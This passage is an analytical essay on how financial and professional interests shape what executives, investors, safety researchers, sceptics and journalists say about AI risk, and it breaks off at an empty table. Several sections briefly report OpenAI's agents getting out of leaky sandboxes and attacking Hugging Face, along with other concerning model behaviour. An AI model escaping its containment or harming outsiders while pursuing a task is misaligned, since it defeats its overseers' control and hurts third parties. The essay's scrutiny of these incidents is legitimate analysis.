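According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm by moving into AI so suddenly. Two years later an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". He may well have believed it. But if Metz's account is right, it is unusually direct evidence of what an executive hoped to gain from reassurance, which outsiders normally have to guess from the company's interests.

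Altman became calmer about AI risk between 2015 and 2024, as OpenAI grew. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. The risk that regulation would hurt his business can't fully explain this change, because in 2026, when OpenAI was larger still, he was again warning that AI might escape human control.

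### Huang and Zuckerberg in September 2026

That September, Huang put the chance of doomsday in 2030 at zero. He also called fears of extinction a "distraction" that is "not grounded on science", as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*. If he is right about the science, there are no good grounds for either Hubinger's figure of above 10 per cent or Huang's own figure of zero.

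Huang's other remarks were more moderate. Hong reports that he accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate and said companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Almost anyone in the debate could agree with that, including Amodei. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026), he also wants the industry to go as fast as it can "irrespective of anyone else", so his case for speed doesn't depend on what China does.

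Zuckerberg answered Amodei's call for a slower pace in a post on 15 September, writing that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely and can slow down by itself (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and had not asked anyone else to wait. He argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*).

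Market pressure discourages some failures, since an agent that books the wrong flight will lose customers. But an agent that helps its user cheat a stranger has done what the user asked, and the victims of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were not the agents' users. Zuckerberg relies on legal liability for such cases, but companies fight hard to avoid it, as Meta did in that March's trial over addiction.

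The delay of Muse supports Zuckerberg's claim that a company can slow down without an agreement. The story was also good marketing for Muse, which Meta had begun to roll out a week before his post (Mediafax, *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*). He added that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other laboratories could do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). An outside evaluator could check that commitment, which makes it more useful than a general assurance, though it is also an easy one for a company that makes its money from billions of users.

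### Yann LeCun after Meta

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Bezos and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

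AMI Labs is betting that large language models are at best a slow way to reach human-level intelligence. LeCun wants to build "world models", systems that learn from reality and predict the results of their actions. If language models are as limited as he thinks, the public has less to fear from them and investors have a reason to fund him instead.

That October he told an audience in Seoul that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). But he hopes that his approach will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", so this reason would no longer hold if AMI Labs succeeded. His other reasons would still apply. He thinks no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually, in one field after another. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building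 jet aircraft. But airliners need approval from public authorities before they carry passengers, while no American authority has to approve an AI model.

LeCun's views cannot have come from his new company, because Zuckerberg had already brought him as support to the 2014 meeting with Musk. LeCun worked for Meta then, and Meta had its own interest in reassuring people about AI. But he has kept the same opinion through a change of employer and business plan, which is some evidence that he believes it.

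In an interview with Forlini (2026), published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said people were to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did what people had asked them to do, he said, but the "sandboxes" meant to isolate them were leaky and badly designed. He thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of computer security. An OpenAI safety researcher made the same criticism that week and gave it as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. LeCun is reassured because the companies could have prevented the attack, but the researcher is worried that they failed to do so.

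LeCun also judges other people's motives differently from Huang, who suspects "ulterior reasons". LeCun calls Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei is sincere. LeCun considers warnings of extinction the worst marketing imaginable, yet he advises people not to listen to chief executives because they have an interest in stressing the power of their products, according to TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*. These views are consistent if companies gain customers by boasting about their products but not by warning of extinction. His advice applies equally to him, as chairman of AMI Labs. He worries that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors, as El Destape's *Está delirando* reports, and he now runs one of those competitors.

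### Andreessen's case for investing

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, and two essays he published in 2023 amount to a moral case for doing so. In "Why AI Will Save the World" he argued that AI is computer code that people own and control, and that it has no desires, so fearing that it will decide to kill everyone is a "category error". He complained that people with this fear offer no testable hypothesis. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI, and wanted American companies to build it as fast and aggressively as they could. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, listed existential risk, technology ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies of progress.

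A reader who accepts both essays will conclude that investors in AI are saving lives and that regulators are causing deaths. The essays therefore serve an investor whose firm could profit from many AI companies if the government lets them grow.

The argument about desires doesn't address what many researchers fear. To do damage, a system only has to pursue its assigned goal in a way people didn't foresee, as OpenAI's agents did. It doesn't need to want anything in the human sense. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is fair, but it also applies to him. He would need to say what an AI system would have to do to convince him that people were losing control of it.

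### Unstoppable and fragile in the US Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how such stories enter lawmaking by looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses expressed often and senators took up. The study covered six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach listed the interest each witness represented, then sorted passages, most about three lines long, into themes.

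The first of three themes was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that OpenAI's current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. People outside industry also made large promises. Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter asking for a pause, estimated the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

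The second theme was inevitability. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Altman spoke as if OpenAI could only release AI gradually or build it in secret and release it all at once, which leaves out the possibility of not building it. Blumenthal doubted that anyone would pause, because developers were in a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement, though the lack of enforcement could equally be an argument for introducing more.

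Leach calls the third theme AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach points out a contradiction across the themes, since industry representatives called AI inevitable but also described it as so fragile that strict rules might stop its progress.

The two claims do not contradict each other if one is about AI as a whole and the other is about the American lead in it. AI may be unstoppable even if the United States could easily lose its lead to China. But this distinction also changes the purpose of light regulation. If the cure for cancer will arrive anyway, strict American rules would mainly threaten the position of American companies.

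The study identifies these beliefs better than it shows where senators got them. Senator Cory Booker also used the image of the genie and the bottle, which Leach cites as a belief that industry and senators share. Booker used it at the first hearing and Nvidia's witness, Dally, at the third, so at least in this case the senator did not get the phrase from Dally. Leach gives examples of each theme but no counts, and the hearings alone cannot show whether any of this talk changed a bill.

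### The race with China

The argument that regulation would hand victory to China assumes that the first country to develop advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage. It also assumes that rules would slow American companies enough to matter, that China would not slow down too, and that a Chinese victory would be worse than any harm caused by America rushing.

How much America can slow down without losing its lead over China depends on the size of that lead. If safety rules delayed American companies by three months, a two-year lead would shrink to 21 months, but a three-month lead would disappear.

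Nobody seems to know the size of America's lead over China. In May 2024 Schmidt told Bloomberg that the United States was two or three years ahead. At Harvard that November he said the country was falling behind, and argued that even a few months' lead could bring a profound advantage. If he meant that China had caught up, closing even a two-year gap would have required China to make two and a half years of progress in six months, five times the American pace. More likely, at least one of his estimates was badly wrong. Schmidt has been close to these questions for years and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so other people's estimates may be no better. Either estimate could also justify hurrying, the first to keep the lead and the second to regain it.

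It is also unclear whether China would race without rules. At one of the Senate hearings, Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, urged senators not to adopt regulations that China had already put in place. If China regulates AI too, American rules would not burden only the American side. But Senator Chris Coons worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforces the values of its Communist Party, and a rule of that kind might do little to slow research.

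The last condition depends on the danger in question. Schmidt mostly worries about people misusing AI to do harm. Having better AI first helps against a hostile state with AI weapons. But if the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligent system, the winner of the race would just be the first to lose control of one. People who fear both dangers have to weigh them against each other, and describing the situation as a "race" doesn't help with that.

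According to Martindale, both Chinese authorities and President Trump dismissed the warnings of September 2026. Each government therefore has a reason to think that if it slowed down, it would do so alone.

The story of a race with China suits Nvidia less well than it suits Trump. Huang argues that excessive regulation would weaken America against China, but he also objects to bans on selling American technology there. CBS News reports that Trump has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers since December 2025, while the most advanced chips remain off limits. Someone who believed the race would decide who rules the world would be unlikely to want to supply China. Huang seems to mean a commercial race for customers, which would make his positions consistent, but losing a market is a poor reason to accept a risk of catastrophe.

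Companies that warn of AI's dangers also invoke the race with China. Amodei uses it in his replacement argument and in his case for limits on chip exports. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law. The policy OpenAI wanted would also have helped it against the authors and publishers who were suing it.

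### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

People with money in AI also paid to get these views into Congress. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began in August 2025, supports light federal rules and opposes a patchwork of state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million in 2025. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules.

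Reported spending totals vary by source. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's count, based on official filings up to 20 October. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives later and larger totals.

| Count | For light federal rules | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on candidates in official filings to 20 October | about $34 million | about $39 million |
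| Totals after the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by Public First's own figures |

On both counts the side that wants stricter rules spent more. But technology money largely paid for both networks, and both promote AI, so that side is not a movement of outsiders. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

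Greg Brockman of OpenAI shows how hard it is to sort people into two camps. He gave $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give as much again, but withdrew after OpenAI's employees protested. In late November he and Altman warned that AI might be beyond human control. He might fear AI and still prefer federal rules to state ones, but he had given a lot of money to the side that wants less regulation.

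The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Public First's side spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary by 39 per cent to 35. After that, the two networks largely avoided close races. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

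Their results are therefore hard to interpret. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. A donor who wants no new law needs less from politicians, though, because blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

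Voters were not especially reassured. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good.

### What would show that the calm is justified

These interests don't make the reassurance false. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell chips, also expect people to stay in control of AI. Needless alarm also does harm. LeCun says some secondary-school pupils are depressed because they have read that AI will wipe out humanity, and if he is right that the danger is overstated, reassuring them does good.

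Several of the reassuring claims could be tested. If leaky sandboxes are the whole problem, break-outs should stop once companies isolate their agents properly, even as the agents become more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. To test the claim against these incidents, outsiders would need to know how many involved a sandbox that a competent security engineer had approved in advance.

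LeCun also says that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces what people already know. Original discoveries by language models in other fields would count against this claim. But the exception for software is a large one, because it includes breaking into computers.

If Zuckerberg is right about the market, companies with better-behaved models should take customers from competitors, and serious incidents should become rarer without new laws. Researchers could check both predictions if companies had to report every incident, but requiring such reports would take a new law or an agreement.

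The limits on chip sales to China can test the claim that nobody can stop AI. If Chinese developers fall well behind without the best chips, the claim is wrong, and American rules on AI would give China less of an advantage.

Huang's estimate of zero is harder to test because he has not said what would change his mind. But in 2023 he insisted that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. If a company builds one that can, he will have to either abandon that rule or become less confident in his estimate.

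## The interests of safety researchers, critics and commentators

Safety researchers, academic critics and journalists also make strong claims about AI and, like executives, seldom say what would change their minds. Some would lose grants, readers or standing if they took those claims back.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw quotes the main passages of Vinsel's essay in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. The critics Vinsel has in mind accept a company's forecast of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers, as if covering a press release "with hellscapes". This makes the company look powerful and the critic look important for having spotted the threat. Vinsel included academics among these critics,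 writing that since at least the 1990s researchers had won significant grants to study the social effects of one "emerging" technology after another, and that many had repeated or even increased the hype.

One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film of September 2020 in which former employees of technology companies warn about social media. According to the Institute for Free Speech, an American advocacy group, the film claims that companies secretly control people with "thought-implanting algorithms". Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* complains that the film credits social media with "godlike control" over users. Such claims help companies that sell advertising, because they imply that the advertising works. The people in the film also gain, because the claims make their past work seem more important. Many of the insiders now speaking out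 built the platforms, as Loeb notes in *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*.

The writer Cory Doctorow made a similar complaint about an April 2022 speech at Stanford in which Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people. In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, Doctorow argues that Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium by claiming that their ads work unusually well, and he imagines them adding "even Obama says so!" to their sales literature. He doubts the claim, citing a Facebook experiment on 61 million users that got about 280,000 more people to vote, less than half of one per cent. Doctorow concedes that this many votes could decide a close election if they all fell in one state. But he thinks social media mostly helps people with extreme views find one another, and he would rather weaken the companies' market power than try to control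 their supposed skill at persuasion.

People who distrust the industry's boasts can still accept some of them. A book extract in Fortune (2024) attacks Silicon Valley for exaggerating what it does, yet calls the tricks shown in the film "well-documented". The extract is referring to addictive design and polarising posts, which is a milder claim than mind control.

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, finds the same mistake in attempts to regulate AI. Amazon and Microsoft offer software that is supposed to recognise emotions from people's faces. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people don't express emotions uniformly, so Sharma considers the task impossible. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use such systems to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Sharma argues that a law based on that fear might stop the police from using the software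 at protests, but employers could still use it to choose staff, and detectives could use it in other investigations. The law would also support the manufacturers' claim that the software works, which could help them sell it wherever people have no protection.

Congress passed no such law, so this argument is about what could happen. Sharma's contrasting case is stronger. Early work on the EU's AI Act focused on fears of mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners argued that emotion recognition had little scientific basis and was already harming people. The final Act bans it in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for criminal investigations. The difference may be due more to politics than to the campaigners' arguments, since Sharma also explains that new laws pass much more easily in the EU than in Congress.

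A critic who repeats a company's boast is wrong only if the boast is false. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces a podcast with Vinsel, applies the idea of criti-hype to the fear that AGI will fire nuclear weapons. Nobody can test that fear directly, but outsiders did test Anthropic's claims about Mythos, and the claim that it could build working attacks held up. Anyone who believed the announcement and warned of AI-run cyberattacks was repeating a boast that was largely true. The press releases for emotion recognition and Mythos looked equally suspicious, and only testing the products could show which claims were true.

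### Which harms scholars study

In 2024 Vinsel added that many academics who denounce technology's harms spend their time on technologies that hardly anybody uses. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary by the education researcher Neil Selwyn, explains that new products are intellectually exciting and that writing about them brings citations, book contracts and research money. Selwyn admits he feels the temptation himself. Hardly any schools use headbands that monitor brain activity, for example, but he could easily add to the critiques of them without checking how many do.

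Vinsel wants researchers to start with people who are suffering, for example from bad housing or a lack of medicine, and then ask what part technology plays. Julia Ticona took a similar approach when she recruited people in insecure jobs at phone shops and petrol stations and learned how they used their phones. Scholars had mostly worried about people who lacked digital access, but these workers drew her attention to the harm of having it.

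Vinsel's rule of waiting for widespread suffering would have delayed scholarship on the dangers of large language models by years. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote about those dangers before ChatGPT existed, when few people had used such a model.

### How the safety field recruits, funds and persuades itself

Safety researchers need that defence even more, because the disaster they fear has never happened. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, studies how people in this field come to believe what they do. It describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

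These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* (a book about the dangers of very advanced AI) and follows debates on online forums about how to do the most good. The student chooses a career in AI safety, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. At nearly every stage the student hears from people who already worry about AI risk. Because people on the forums treat a career as a way to do the most good, someone who chooses AI safety can easily conclude that few other careers matter as much.

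Agreement inside such a field is weak evidence that the shared belief is right. Suppose that 1,000 students read the case for existential risk and 100 find it convincing. If 80 of those 100 go into AI safety, along with 9 of the 900 who were unconvinced, about 90 per cent of the field's 89 new members are convinced, compared with 10 per cent of the students who read the case. The same thing must happen among critics of AI and among cancer researchers, so it does not show that the belief is wrong, but outsiders shouldn't treat a field's members as a random sample of the people who have considered the case.

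Money also helped spread the field's ideas. In 2022 much of it came from the Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried gave away money from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Ahmed and colleagues write that its grants increased the community's influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

Researchers have since become less dependent on a single donor. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 study of the field's money and publications, found that the field once had one main donor but that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Venture capitalists have also invested about $268 million in safety start-ups and expect a profit, which gives those start-ups a reason to keep their customers worried. But money does not seem to determine what researchers study. Interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside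 AI models, attracted 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Grants are an incomplete measure, because they leave out researchers employed by AI companies.

Some of the sharpest criticism of careers in the field comes from its own forums. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post on how to build the field, describes an argument popular in effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) that people multiply their impact by recruiting two others like themselves. The post jokingly calls this a "pyramid scheme". If everybody followed the argument, nobody would be left to do the research. A field could grow this way for years without learning whether its research works, and its members might mistake the growth for success.

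The field also has trouble keeping people who disagree. *casebash's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that organisations that forecast or test AI need staff with different views to counter bias. But it also argues that funders who fear existential risk have less reason to support an organisation if its less worried employees leave to profit from the AI boom. That may be a reasonable way to spend money on safety, but managers could then protect their grants by hiring only worried people, and their forecasts would show more agreement than exists among informed people.

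The Future Fund estimated a 15 per cent chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control. It promised $500,000 for any published analysis that moved this estimate down to 7 per cent or up to 35. An organisation that only wanted to hear that its work was important would be unlikely to pay someone to show that the danger was half as big. However, entrants had to post or link their work on one of three forums where most readers already took the danger seriously, and to win they had to change the fund's own opinion.

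Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people who fear existential risk avoided academia's problems by building an intellectual world outside the universities, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One remedy is to make them argue with outsiders, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2022 with a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, tried to persuade each other about existential risks. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director discusses the "stark differences" in views of AI risk. People who mostly talk to colleagues they recruited could easily miss such differences.

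### Andrew Ng on the rewards for predicting doom

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch, Ng describes the incentives to raise alarm about AI. Besides investment, publicity and rules that burden competitors, he lists two rewards open to people outside the large companies. They can present themselves as saviours, for instance by promising a law that will protect the public from extinction. They can also persuade legislators to regulate AI and then sell companies help with compliance. Ng saw this conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB 1047.

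In Ng's account, people can become alarmists without being greedy. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI and gets attention or praise, which encourages a stronger statement. After a few steps, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said, so they keep going. Ng says he has watched this happen but doesn't name anyone, which makes his claim hard to check.

He also writes that it is hard to guess why a particular person acts as they do, so he prefers to argue about a policy's effects. Most of the letter nevertheless speculates about people's motives. He is open about his own position, however, describing himself as "strongly pro open source", and open-source developers had much to lose from laws like SB 1047.

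### Sceptics by the same standard

Praise can push sceptics towards extremes just as easily. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks people with provocative opinions get more attention and "self-radicalize", until the opinion is "an identity, a personal brand". His example is Ed Zitron, who writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry.

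According to Longreads (2025), Zitron is a publicist whose clients are mostly technology companies, including some in AI, and he promises his audience "some great comeuppance for the industry". *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) reports that his podcast has reached the top 20 technology shows on Spotify. Admirers think he earned this audience. *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (Molloy, 2025) credits him with saying, as technology journalists won't, that hype and bad arithmetic are propping up an unsustainable bubble. Either way, he would stand to lose by announcing that the industry had turned out well.

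Luu compared some of Zitron's predictions with what happened. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Their revenue grew as follows:

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $201 billion | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $403 billion | 15% | 23% |
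| Microsoft | $305 billion | 17% | 18% |

Zitron also said in January 2026 that AI models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Another writer, Timothy B. Lee, found that a spreadsheet Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's revenue left out the first ten days of February and counted the first ten days of March twice.

Luu chose which predictions to check and has a very low opinion of Zitron's work, so the selection may be biased against Zitron. Even so, the revenue figures clearly contradict the prediction. Zitron's larger claim about a bubble could still be true, because a company's revenue can grow quickly while it spends more on AI than it will ever earn back.

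In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton published an article called "The phony comforts of AI skepticism". According to Read's summary in *The AI backlash backlash*, Newton suggested that many critics were wilfully ignoring how powerful and important AI was becoming. The word "comforts" in his title implies that they had something to gain from doing so.

Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, replied that Newton had set up a false choice between thinking AI is fake and thinking it is dangerous. Many sceptics think it is both, which is consistent, since a hiring program can do a lot of harm because it works badly. But this does not answer the charge that sceptics ignore progress. A critic can be right about harmful products and still make that mistake, and anyone who said in January 2026 that models had not improved for a year was ignoring a great deal of progress.

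Books commit their authors to a position even more firmly. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna contrast "boosters", who expect AI to bring utopia, with "doomers", who expect collapse or extinction, according to KQED. They argue that the two views are closely related because both assume that AI is all-powerful and inevitable, according to Voices of VR. The publisher's sample opens with praise for Bender and Hanna from other well-known critics of the industry, including Gebru. Bender and Hanna would find it embarrassing to decide that AI works after publishing a book with that title and that praise in its first pages.

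That doesn't make the argument wrong, but one weakness is that many people who fear extinction do not think AI is inevitable. A demand like the pause letter's would make no sense if it were. Boosters and doomers, despite their opposite hopes, do often agree that AI will become very powerful, but this may be because it is true.

### Three factions and their claims to power

In October 2023 the security expert Schneier, in *AI Risks*, an essay he wrote with Nathan Sanders, divided the people who warn about AI into three factions:

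- Doomsayers fear extinction and talk about "safety". They include technology leaders with enormous power to shape the discussion.
- Reformers fear racist policing, biased hiring and exploited workers, and talk about "ethics" or "integrity". They want regulators to deal with these problems now.
- Warriors fear terrorists or a Chinese victory and talk about "security". Many would gain from military contracts and from the lighter oversight that defence technology usually gets.

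Schneier and Sanders call the debate "a contest about control and power". They mean that each faction's story affects how society distributes resources and whom it holds responsible. This is a useful way to read a manifesto, because proposals that sound technical often determine who will be in charge.

Schneier and Sanders do not treat each group's motives evenly. They openly agree with the reformers, whom they describe as motivated by knowing what it is like to be harmed by an algorithm, but they present Hinton and Bengio as "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits. A doomsayer could write a similar essay in which the reformers are defending their careers and Hinton fears for his grandchildren. Schneier and Sanders also discuss Musk's reported views on who should have children and who should vote, which have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. One reader,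 Medo, complained in the comments that this discredits a concern by association.

All three factions understandably want power, since nobody can prevent discrimination or extinction without making companies do things they would rather not do. Schneier and Sanders also want some power. They propose a publicly directed AI project to compete with the companies, and this project would need a large budget and expert advisers. Voters could fairly ask who would run it and how they could remove those people if it went badly.

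### Why extremes suit journalists

Belshaw believes that algorithms now reward only things that are "amazing or terrible". He co-wrote a measured report on AI for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, with good points and bad ones, and says such work does not lead to outlandish headlines. Vice was open about its own part in this, calling criti-hype a kind of doomerism that "we're often fond of" at its technology site.

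Journalists also depend on their sources. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had told him AGI was about to arrive. *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, starts from this remark. These sources know more than most people, but many of them talk to one another, so ten of them may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

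Steven Levy, who has written about technology companies for decades, told CJR that after his book on Facebook, the company said he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get such access again. Its chief executive now prefers a podcaster who won't press him on difficult issues. OpenAI and Anthropic have been more welcoming because, as Levy put it, "they want their stories told". A reporter who accepts that access can still write a critical article, but may wonder whether the company will grant access again.

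Reporters can also build an audience without access. Wired has made itself very unpopular with technology executives and more popular than ever with everyone else, according to CJR's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026). Outlets can sell corrections of exaggeration too. MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction* is an award entry for a package of articles about what AI can and can't do, and the magazine notes that it coined the title. Careful journalism deserves readers and prizes, but an outlet known for exposing hype has a reason to keep finding it, just as one known for scoops from the laboratories has a reason to believe what the laboratories say.

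### When a sense of importance becomes self-aggrandisement

Almost everyone who spends years in a field, whether nursing or history, thinks it is important, and many of them are right. A charge of self-aggrandisement therefore needs further evidence, such as someone defending a claim no matter what the results show.

Luu compares Zitron with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Kurzweil kept forecasting very fast progress that did not come, while Zitron kept forecasting that progress would stop. When a prediction failed, each could protect it by making a similar one with a later date.

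When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, critics of people who fear extinction from AI thought it counted against them. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, several of those people said their case had never depended on AGI arriving soon. That is a good answer from anyone who had always said the date was uncertain, but a poor one from anyone who had used a close date to recruit staff or raise money. Sceptics who treated GPT-5 as proof that progress had ended have the same difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra made enormous gains a year later.

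Another sign is that someone who predicts a disaster claims credit whatever happens, either for foreseeing it or for preventing it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich came close to this. In 1971 he said he would bet even money that England would not exist in 2000, and when it survived, he said that it was "having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else". He also predicted mass starvation that never came. According to the journalist Dan Gardner, whom Luu cites, Ehrlich later took credit for foreseeing AIDS and global warming but rarely admitted his mistakes about famine and shortages.

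Warnings sometimes prevent disasters, so safety researchers need an honest way to claim success. They could say in advance what kind of accident a precaution would prevent, and by when they would expect that accident without it. If companies ignored the advice and nothing happened by then, the researchers would have been wrong. If some companies followed it and had fewer accidents than the rest, the researchers would deserve some credit, provided the companies were otherwise similar. If every company followed it and nothing happened, nobody could tell whether the precaution had worked or the danger had never existed.

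A claim also becomes impossible to refute when its supporters treat every opponent as corrupt, because they then accept evidence only from people who already agree with them. Luu begins by listing personal investments because many sceptics dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as a self-interested liar. Some people alarmed about AI risk could dismiss Ng in the same way for loving open source.

Finally, people tend to grade their own predictions generously. Kurzweil's admirers cite an accuracy of 86 per cent, while Luu checked the same predictions and got 7 per cent. The gap is so wide that the two sides must disagree about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil could have avoided much of the argument by agreeing with a critic in advance on what would count as a miss.

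## How much an interested speaker's word is worth

Unlike Kurzweil's predictions for 2011, a prediction that AI will kill everyone in the 2030s can't be checked yet. Until it can, most people have to rely on the word of better-informed people, many of whom work for AI companies.

Mary Phuong, who works for Google DeepMind, appeared in a series of filmed interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, which the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. When marketing came up, she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. That is sensible advice, but viewers still have to work out how suspicious to be.

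The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. An umbrella seller who says it will rain this afternoon wants to sell umbrellas, but that doesn't affect whether it will rain. Likewise, proving that Anthropic gains from a warning, or Nvidia from a reassurance, doesn't show whether either statement is true.

A speaker's motive starts to matter when listeners can't check the claim themselves. A customer in a windowless shop who hears an umbrella seller predict rain has only the seller's word, and would want to know whether the seller predicts rain every day. If so, the forecast is no evidence of rain, even though it will sometimes be right.

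Readers can judge much of what AI executives say without relying on the speaker's word. Amodei's case for faster progress in biology rests on reasons that a biologist can examine, so dismissing it because Anthropic needs investors is a fallacy. But when Coxon describes what senior researchers say in private, outsiders can't hear it for themselves, so they have to ask what besides its truth might have led him to say it.

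### From motives to probabilities

Bayes' rule turns that question into arithmetic. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if the claim is false)

The prior odds describe the listener's opinion before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI model is dangerous. The prior odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. The table shows what the listener should think after hearing from three imaginary speakers who know the model well.

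| Speaker | Chance of warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of warning if it is harmless | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
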